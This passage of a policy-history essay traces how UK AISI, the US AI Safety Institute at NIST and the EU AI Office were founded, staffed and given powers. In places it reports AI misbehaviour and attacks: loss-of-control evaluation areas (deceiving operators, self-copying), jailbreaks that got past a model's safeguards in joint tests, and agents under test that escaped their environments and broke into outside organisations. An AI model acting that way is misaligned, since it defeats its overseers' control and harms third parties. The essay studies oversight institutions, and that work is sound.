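Lawrence, another witness, was "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise. He had worked with the government for seven years, and public money already supported research centres on trustworthy and responsible AI, including through two investments of £30 million each. He thought ministers and the press had given these too little attention. He had led the council's work on the subject and so had an interest in defending it, but his point bears on how much the UK had to build from nothing. However, the expertise he meant was in universities and research programmes, and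 he did not claim that regulators had it.

Lawrence also described a trade-off from management research. A central group can take in deep technical expertise quickly, but it struggles to spread that expertise through the rest of the organisation. Specialists placed close to everyday operations understand the problems better and build things that people use. The UK had chosen a central group, so on Lawrence's account it could expect fast progress on testing models but more difficulty passing what it learned to departments and regulators. He wondered why the government did not do the security work in the Ministry of Defence.

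Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company that releases open models, proposed dividing AI risks between existing regulators and the taskforce. He saw the use of an unsuitable model in a sensitive setting, such as a chatbot that gives financial advice, as a product-safety problem for the regulators of finance, data protection and medicines. He expected the taskforce to deal with risks from new capabilities in the largest models, such as helping someone make a dangerous molecule. His company had a commercial interest in limiting the heaviest testing to the largest models, but his scheme fits the arrangement the UK was building. It also shows a gap in that arrangement, because neither the regulators nor the taskforce had clear responsibility for deliberate misuse, including disinformation and attacks on software.

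### The Bletchley summit and the split of the taskforce

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and opened with demonstrations by the taskforce's researchers. Before it, the government had published papers on the risks, including one from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023), which had gathered evidence from more than 50 experts between April and September. Some officials were therefore already studying frontier risks while ministers still presented the taskforce as a project for growth.

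Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. According to the AI Safety Institute, they agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The countries also agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence. Bengio would chair the group writing it, and the new institute would provide his secretariat.

Sunak launched the institute on the second day. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, includes endorsements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute would test. Their support made access to the models easier, but a body that depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines has reason to be careful about criticising them. The institute also began with partnerships with its planned US counterpart and with Singapore.

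The taskforce had three jobs by this time, but only one moved to the institute. Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) that the institute took over safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the search for new uses of AI in the public sector and the work to strengthen the UK's AI capabilities. Those two jobs were most of what ministers had announced in April, and in September, according to BusinessCloud, the taskforce still planned to build them up itself in the coming months. A separate DSIT unit, the Central AI Risk Function, would receive information from the institute and pass it to the rest of government.

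The research team, Hogarth and the advisory board moved to the institute. The government promised it the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need. The government also promised it priority access to a new national supercomputer in Bristol.

### The founding paper

The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. In the foreword, Donelan compared the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that caught the West off guard in 1957.

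This is an unusual aim for a public safety body. A harm regulator succeeds when it prevents or remedies injuries, whereas the institute could meet its aim by finding out early what a model could do, even if nobody acted on the warning. The UK government hoped the institute's evaluations would work as an early warning system, much as Whittlestone and Clark had proposed in 2021, but acknowledged that tests might not reveal everything a model could do or prove that its safeguards worked.

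The statement that the institute "is not a regulator" left the white paper's plan in place. The institute would supply existing regulators and ministers with evidence about the most advanced models. The government planned for knowledge to move mainly from the new institute to the regulators, the opposite of what the transfer claim implies. The government did take some ideas from older kinds of oversight. Safeguard tests could draw on good practice in auditing, and the proposed channels for reporting harms and sharing information had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety.

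The paper gives four areas for the first evaluations:

1. Dual-use capabilities are skills that could help malicious actors, for example in cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation or acquiring weapons.
2. Societal impacts include psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination.
3. System safety and security covers how well a model's safeguards hold against attack and whether its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are secure.
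4. Loss of control concerns abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help and adapting to people's attempts to intervene.

The institute would use different experts and methods for different areas. For dual-use capabilities, it could draw on specialists inside government, including the defence and security community. For societal impacts, the government cited work by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, and by outside research organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Some testing for societal impacts would happen after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. Harm regulators also often start from such material, but the government did not name any of them as a source for these evaluations.

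### A catastrophic-risk body or a mixed one

Many of the facts suggest that the taskforce was meant to address catastrophic risks. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress threats to public safety and global security, and Hogarth openly put national security first. Three of the seven advisers held national security posts, and none worked for a consumer, privacy or equality regulator. Most of the early partners studied dangerous capabilities. In its second report, the taskforce again gave cyberattacks and biology as its leading examples of risk.

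The founding paper supports a broader reading. One of its four areas consists almost entirely of harms that people already suffer, and the dual-use area includes cybercrime and disinformation as well as weapons. The government defined AI safety as preventing many kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm, to individuals or to the whole world. It planned research on detecting bias in training data and on reducing the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create. The institute could even examine AI systems built for a single task if their potential for harm was high enough. The government's launch announcement described risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

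Hiring shows the institute's priorities more clearly than its mandate does. A wide mandate is easy to write, particularly for a government that wants dozens of countries and several companies to support a new institute, whereas good researchers were scarce and each appointment meant doing without another. The taskforce had brought in Siddarth and Huang to develop evaluations of societal effects, but that work started smaller than the work on severe risks. The mandate was mixed, but the hiring indicates that the institute's leaders gave priority to catastrophic risks in 2023.

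On either reading, it grew out of a ministry rather than a harm regulator. Its first money came from a programme for national capability, and even its work on bias and privacy was to build on policy research. The UK experience therefore counts against the literal version of the transfer claim, although the government never gave a regulator the money, political backing and early access to models that it gave the taskforce.

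## 2023–2024: The US places its institute inside a standards agency

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and placed it inside NIST. NIST already tested other people's software and had just published a general guide to AI risks. The US institute therefore had more to build on than the UK's, which was a new unit in a ministry, but it had far less money.

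### A measurement agency without regulatory power

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because poor measurement was holding back American industry. NIST says the United Kingdom, Germany and other economic rivals had better measurement infrastructure at the time. The agency had roughly 3,400 employees in early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, and its work ranges from atomic clocks to computer chips. NIST's *General Information* describes it as a "non-regulatory federal agency" whose mission is to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness.

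NIST is therefore a standards body, not a harm regulator. It publishes voluntary standards and guidelines for companies, usually after circulating drafts and collecting comments from those companies. Other authorities sometimes make the guidelines compulsory, which gives NIST considerable indirect influence, but it cannot demand a company's records or take a product off the market. Its tests of face recognition software were also voluntary for developers.

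### The AI Risk Management Framework

In 2020 Congress told NIST to write a guide to managing the risks of AI. The agency worked on it for 18 months and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's announcement. It published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI.

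NIST's AI risk management framework covers three broad groups of harm: harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. According to the summary *NIST released its AI risk management framework*, harm to people includes medical distress and the loss of civil liberties, and harm to organisations includes security breaches and financial losses. Harm to ecosystems includes damage to the natural environment or to global financial networks. In its announcement, NIST gave chatbots and decisions on job and loan applications as examples. Regulators already handled most of these harms.

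The framework divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that screens loan applicants with AI, for example, would first decide who is responsible for the system (govern) and work out whom it could harm (map). It would then compare error rates across groups of applicants (measure) and correct, restrict or withdraw the system if the results were bad (manage). Fairness, "with harmful bias managed", is one of its seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which also include safety, security and privacy.

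NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) mentions severe risks only briefly, in a passage on priorities. It advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if "catastrophic risks are present" or severe harms are already occurring, until they can manage the risks. NIST acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks, and it left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A company that followed the framework would still need a test for identifying catastrophic risks.

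### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers both everyday harms and catastrophic risks at length but assigns them largely to different parts of government.

For the gravest risks, the order created the category of the "dual-use foundation model". This is a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. It must also be trained on broad data, usable in many settings, and very good, or easily made very good, at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

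- The model could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software automatically.
- It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. The definition is therefore about what a model can do, while a consumer or discrimination case is usually about what a company has done with it.

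Biden said his administration would not accept uses of AI that harm people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". The order calls for holding developers and users of AI to "standards that protect against unlawful discrimination and abuse", and lists hiring, housing and health care as areas where AI had already deepened bias. It assigned most of this work to departments and regulators already working in those areas.

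| Task | Responsible body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models | NIST | Required |
| Extend the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI | NIST | Required |
| Build tools to test models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats | Department of Energy | Required |
| Collect developers' reports on training, security and test results | Department of Commerce | Required |
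| Coordinate enforcement of civil rights law in cases involving AI | Attorney General | Required |
| Issue guidance on software that screens tenants | Department of Housing and Urban Development | Required |
| Issue guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors | Department of Labor | Required |
| Consider making lenders check their models for bias | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Encouraged |
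| Consider using existing powers to protect competition, consumers and workers | FTC | Encouraged |

The order uses the word "encouraged" because some regulators are legally independent. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, so Biden invited them to act, whereas he gave NIST a deadline of 270 days. The order therefore gave the main consumer regulator no new duty, money or access to models, though this does not show that Biden considered fraud or biased lending less important. The order gave NIST a programme of work on biological and cyber risks, named the energy and homeland security departments as its partners in that work, and allowed the commerce secretary to choose any others.

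The order did impose a compulsory requirement on frontier developers. Using the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to make them report their training plans, the security of their models and the results of their safety tests. Until the department set its own conditions, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The department held the power to require these reports, and NIST's job was to write the guidance on which companies would base their tests.

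Red-teaming, one of the methods in the order, applies to both kinds of harm. It is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it as an adversary would. The order's definition includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as misuse and unforeseen behaviour. A tester looking for racist answers and a tester looking for instructions on making a pathogen can use some of the same techniques to get past a model's safeguards, but they need very different knowledge to judge the answers.

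### The founding of the institute

The order gave its tasks to the Commerce Department and NIST, and the department set up the institute to help carry them out. This mattered later because the institute outlasted the order, which President Donald Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-made bioweapons and huge cyberattacks could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for a man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a father to go to prison because of biased face recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

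The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) gave the institute two kinds of work. The institute would evaluate models and put NIST's risk framework into practice by creating guidelines, tools and benchmarks for dealing with "dangerous capabilities". It would also write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarks for AI-generated content, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. As in the UK, the government expected the new institute to pass knowledge to the regulators of everyday harms.

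The AI Risk Management Framework is stronger evidence that capacity carries over than anything in the British case. NIST had written it mainly about everyday harms, and the White House made it the starting point for an institute that would test for severe ones. The framework provided a vocabulary and an orderly process, but the institute still had to get its methods for testing dangerous capabilities elsewhere.

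NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in a statement that the institute would "harness talent and expertise from NIST and the broader AI community", according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*.

### A small staff with few people from NIST

Congress provided little money for the institute. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish it. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff that October, when the British institute had dozens of researchers and around £100 million. They also found that the process leading to the Bletchley summit had strongly influenced the American institute, so both Britain and NIST shaped its design.

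The Commerce Department named the institute's first two leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had advised Biden on economic policy at the White House. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added five more people in April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. None came from NIST. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised the British taskforce, became head of AI safety. ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* described his job as overseeing evaluations of models for national security concerns. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, came from another part of the Commerce Department, FedScoop reported. Adam Russell, from the University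 of Southern California, became chief vision officer, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, became senior adviser. Mark Latonero moved from the White House science office to lead international work.

None of the seven came directly from a harm regulator, though their earlier work included everyday harms. Tabassi's framework covers bias and privacy, and Reich had written about the ethics of technology. But the person in charge of testing had built his career on risks from future AI systems. At the Alignment Research Center, he had started the testing project that later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, according to the official biography quoted in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*.

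In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practices, and to support the organisations working on them. The second goal resembles what NIST does for any technology. In February the Commerce Department had announced a consortium of more than 200 outside members, including AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, to help with guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations and watermarks. NIST had long used such groups to draft standards, and this one gave a dozen employees access to far more expertise than their own. It also gave the companies a part in writing the guidelines for testing their own products.

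### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Christiano's appointment caused an argument before Raimondo announced it. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said NIST employees and scientists had threatened to resign. One said the department had rushed his hiring through in secret. The critics objected to his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future. They feared these ties would compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity".

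SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) noted that Christiano had also once put the chance that AI development would end in doom at 50%. NIST's scientists normally test a measurement against repeated observations, but nobody can do that with such a figure. VentureBeat reported a wider complaint that people concerned with extinction draw attention away from bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity.

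Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, gave the fullest public reply. He noted that the executive order told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He thought fast hiring deserved praise because the order's deadlines required it. But he understood the scientists' unease, because NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and evaluating "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was new. He said Raimondo should reconsider if NIST's best scientists left over one appointment.

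Raimondo appointed Christiano the following month and called the new leaders "the best in their fields". The department did not answer the complaint directly and told Ars Technica that it did not comment on staffing, according to an article reposted on NewsBlur. Ars Technica found no public sign that NIST employees were planning to leave. Because the only sources for the threats were anonymous, it is hard to know how many people were opposed.

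The objections to Christiano's affiliations have little bearing on whether he could test a model. The concern about method is more serious, because NIST built its reputation on measuring things it could observe, while the new institute had to estimate what a model might do in an attacker's hands. Kaushik's defence depends on the same distinction, because if the order's tasks needed an outside specialist, NIST's existing expertise was not enough for them.

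In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee made a separate complaint, that NIST had not been transparent about research grants planned for the institute and had not announced a competition for them. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. The members wanted a fair procedure, which NIST could have provided without changing its view of the risks.

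### Agreements with developers and the first joint tests

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks, and planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were voluntary, like NIST's face recognition tests.

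In their first joint test, the US institute and UK AISI examined the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. They published the results in November. For most areas, they compared the model's scores on set tasks with those of other models. To test the safeguards, they tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and they noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses.

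In December the institutes published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason at length before answering. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The challenges that only o1 solved were all about cryptography.

Both reports called the findings preliminary, since the testers had limited time and resources. A score of 45% also doesn't directly measure how much damage an attacker could do, because practice challenges have known solutions and real targets usually have defenders. The tests could show that one model was more capable than another and reveal weak safeguards in time for the developer to improve them.

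The design of these tests reflects NIST's experience, particularly in the common tasks and comparison models. But their content came from a newer field, and the British institute ran the same kinds of tests without a standards laboratory behind it. An institute evidently did not need a background in measuring everyday products to do this work, at least if it had enough money to hire specialists.

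In July 2024 NIST published a companion to its risk framework that extended the existing approach to generative AI. It lists 12 risks, from harmful bias and privacy loss to help with chemical and biological weapons. At the same time, the institute released its first guidance, a separate draft on preventing the deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models. NIST continued its broad work on AI harms while the institute concentrated on the more dangerous uses.

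### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the institute announced a taskforce to bring in weapons and security experts from the rest of government, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute chaired it, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- The Department of Defense took part, including its AI office and the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence.
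- The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories.
- The Department of Homeland Security took part, including its cybersecurity agency.
- The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, also joined.

The taskforce's members would contribute expertise and technical facilities, develop new evaluations and conduct joint risk assessments. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. The taskforce implemented part of a presidential memorandum on AI and national security from the previous month. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

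The initial list of TRAINS members included no consumer, privacy or civil rights regulator. This is unsurprising for a national security taskforce, and the institute could have consulted those regulators elsewhere. But TRAINS was the institute's most developed partnership inside the US government, and it connected the institute to the agencies that knew about weapons and attacks. The institute had inherited NIST's position as a neutral technical body that companies could work with voluntarily, which probably made it easier for developers and security agencies to cooperate with it.

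### What the institute inherited from NIST

NIST gave the institute its legal home, its general approach to risk and its practice of writing voluntary guidance with industry. Tabassi brought direct experience of that work. Most of the other leaders were new to the agency, and so was most of the work on frontier models, including access to unreleased models and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Like the British case, the American one doesn't support the literal version of the transfer claim, because no harm regulator became the frontier-risk body. It gives more support to the looser version. NIST had spent years studying bias, privacy and reliability, and the resulting framework gave the institute a public set of terms and procedures on its first day. But NIST studied everyday harms without policing them, so its contribution is better evidence for the value of measurement than of enforcement.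 The institute also still needed outside specialists, as the dispute over Christiano had shown before it tested its first model.

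## 2021–2026: The EU adds the largest models to a product-safety law

UK AISI and the US institute both began without the power to compel developers to do anything. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office can demand documents from companies, and the Commission can order access to a model or take it off the market. These powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission first drafted as a law on unsafe and unfair products. The office is therefore the best candidate for an example of a frontier-risk body that grew out of harm regulation.

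### A law on products and their uses

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, keeps a record of the checks and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities then inspect goods on sale and can order the manufacturer to withdraw or recall dangerous ones. The final Act's title lists the older laws it amends. Most of them concern the safety of vehicles, aircraft, trains or ships' equipment, and one lets organisations sue on behalf of consumers.

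The Commission added fundamental rights to the usual aims of health and safety. It then graded AI systems by their use, on a scale that Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* describes as running from minimal to unacceptable risk:

- It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities.
- It allowed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or controlling a safety component in a machine, if the developer managed the risks, documented the system and provided for human oversight.
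- It required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, so that people would know they were dealing with AI.
- It left most other uses without new duties.

A company selling recruitment software, for example, would have to check its training data for bias before putting the product on sale. A market surveillance authority could later request its documents, evaluate the system and impose a fine (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The rules target harms like those Dutch parents had suffered in the childcare benefits scandal.

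### Duties for models without a single use

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It graded AI systems by their use, which left the same gap as the UK's white paper because a general-purpose model has no single use. EU governments discussed the problem during 2022 and included general-purpose AI in their common position that December, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for foundation models to its own position in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy were still objecting to binding rules for models in November, but negotiators reached an agreement on 8 December.

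The final Act sets two levels of duties for these models. Providers, the companies that put models on the market, generally have to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. If a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order.

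1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reproduces a Commission announcement whose examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A provider therefore has to consider catastrophic risks and some everyday ones under the same duty.

The legislators gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over general-purpose models. National authorities would have struggled to share this work, because a model sold from California reaches all 27 member states at once and few governments had anyone who could test it. A single enforcer also avoids disputes over which country should lead a case, the issue on which Italy's privacy authority later lost its fine against OpenAI.

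### The founding decision of January 2024

The European Commission set up the office before the Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February so that preparations could start "as soon as possible". The recitals, which give the reasons for the decision, begin with AI's benefits and the harm that particular uses can do to public interests and fundamental rights. They then discuss the EU's need to understand the "capabilities, trends and potential risks" of the most advanced models, but do not mention weapons or loss of human control.

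The decision placed the office inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy. The department had drafted the AI Act, funded AI research and begun enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The office follows the department's annual plan and is not a separate agency.

The office regulates, tests and promotes AI. It investigates possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, watches for unforeseen risks and develops ways to evaluate what the models can do, especially very large models with systemic risks. It helps national authorities with banned and high-risk uses. It also has to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to European competitiveness. The UK taskforce started with a similar mix of tasks, but the UK government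 left the work on adoption in the ministry when it created the institute.

The office's first funding also came from digital policy. The Commission told the department to find the officials among its own staff, and paid for contract staff and operations from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the development and use of digital technology. The office therefore grew, legally and financially, out of a department that partly regulated harms and partly promoted the industry.

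### Existing work and a new safety unit

The office's organisation took effect on 16 June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). EUbusiness' *EU’s new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes five units, four of which continued or built on kinds of work that the department already did:

| Unit | Main work | Earlier work in the same department |
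|---|---|---|
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funding research and development | EU research funding |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Carrying out the EU's AI strategy and encouraging businesses to use AI | The EU's plan for coordinating national AI policies |
| AI for Societal Good | Projects such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Programmes for using AI in particular sectors |
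| Regulation and Compliance | Applying the AI Act, investigating breaches and administering sanctions | Drafting the Act |
| AI Safety | Identifying systemic risks of very capable models and working out how to test for them | No comparable programme for frontier models |

The table traces the work rather than individual officials because the founding decision does not name the units they came from. The office later gained a sixth unit, for health and life science, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

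The AI Safety unit had to search more widely for its technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) identifies Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, as the unit's first member. Brauner had co-written the TIME essay arguing that audits of present-day AI could help prevent extinction. Simon Möller joined from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Transformer named only these three recruits, and none of them came from a consumer, privacy or platform regulator.

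Hiring was slow. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies paid. Candidates had to be EU citizens and often waited months for a decision, and the Commission was under pressure to balance nationalities. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, and at least two employees left for UK AISI. More than a year after the office opened, the safety unit still had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has since appointed the adviser, who supports model testing.

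The Commission announced "more than 140" employees for the AI Office in May 2024, before it had hired them. A year later the office had 100 employees and planned to reach 140 by the end of 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

In 2026, in response to revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The headcount doesn't show whether they could test a frontier model well.

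MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Commission then planned to hire 53 more people for central enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) put the expansion at 38 people.

Some of the AI Office's existing officials may have come from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, since both teams belong to the same department and the founding decision allowed it to redeploy its own staff. The evidence does not establish that they did. The two teams also competed for resources. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, noted in the European Business Review that Virkkunen had promised the platform team 200 staff. He asked for at least as many in the AI Office's compliance and safety units.

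### Procedures from platform law

The evidence for borrowed methods is much stronger. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines, including how they deal with illegal content and risks to children. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* sets out the detailed procedure for those cases. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* reused much of it for general-purpose AI models.

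| Matter | Digital Services Act procedure, 2023 | AI Act procedure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may have to open to the Commission | Its databases and algorithms | Its model, including the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure |
| How the Commission checks that outside experts are independent | It looks for shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and for contracts with the company in the previous 24 months | It looks for the same links, and for contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months |
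| Who may see the unredacted case file | A limited number of named outside lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts | The same groups, in almost identical wording |
| How long those people have to ask for wider access | One week | One week |

The Commission could copy its earlier solution for access to the case file almost unchanged, because these rules do not depend on the technology. Whether a company is accused of ignoring illegal posts or a biological risk, it needs to see the evidence, and the firms that supplied that evidence want to protect their secrets.

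The EU had to add rules on technical access that were not in its 2023 provisions on access to platforms' databases and algorithms. An evaluator may need to change a model's internal state while using it, so the 2026 rules allow access at every level open to the provider's own employees. The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also set minimum connection speeds, since a slow connection could spoil a large test.

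Under its founding decision, the office was to work on testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre that opened in 2023 to support enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Technical methods could plausibly pass from platforms to frontier models through the centre, because its staff already studied how large companies' algorithms behave. But the decision does not specify any methods to reuse.

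The office can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts. Under EU rules, the panel can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model if a simple majority agrees. The Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but for a year the office could only engage with providers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Much of its early work was on a voluntary code of practice, which companies could sign to show how they would comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers:

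1. It can request information. A request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
2. It can evaluate a model, with its own staff or outside experts, if the information it receives is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks.
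3. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market provisionally, before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach.
4. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

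The power to recall a model comes from product-safety law. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off for European customers, but if a developer has published the weights, users may have copies that a recall can't remove.

Legislators also gave the office more everyday work in 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, it now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over many AI systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The office that checks for weapons risks may therefore also have to investigate a misleading chatbot. In a presentation on these changes, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission compared the help it expected from national authorities, such as on-site investigations, to their role in competition cases.

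### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first information requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training-data summaries. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests in total, whereas Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright requests alone.

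The timing was partly a response to two incidents in July. OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent under test had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

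In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic to give details of the breaches and say whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

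On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' answers. By then the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules or announced a restriction, recall or compulsory evaluation of any model.

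### The research exemption

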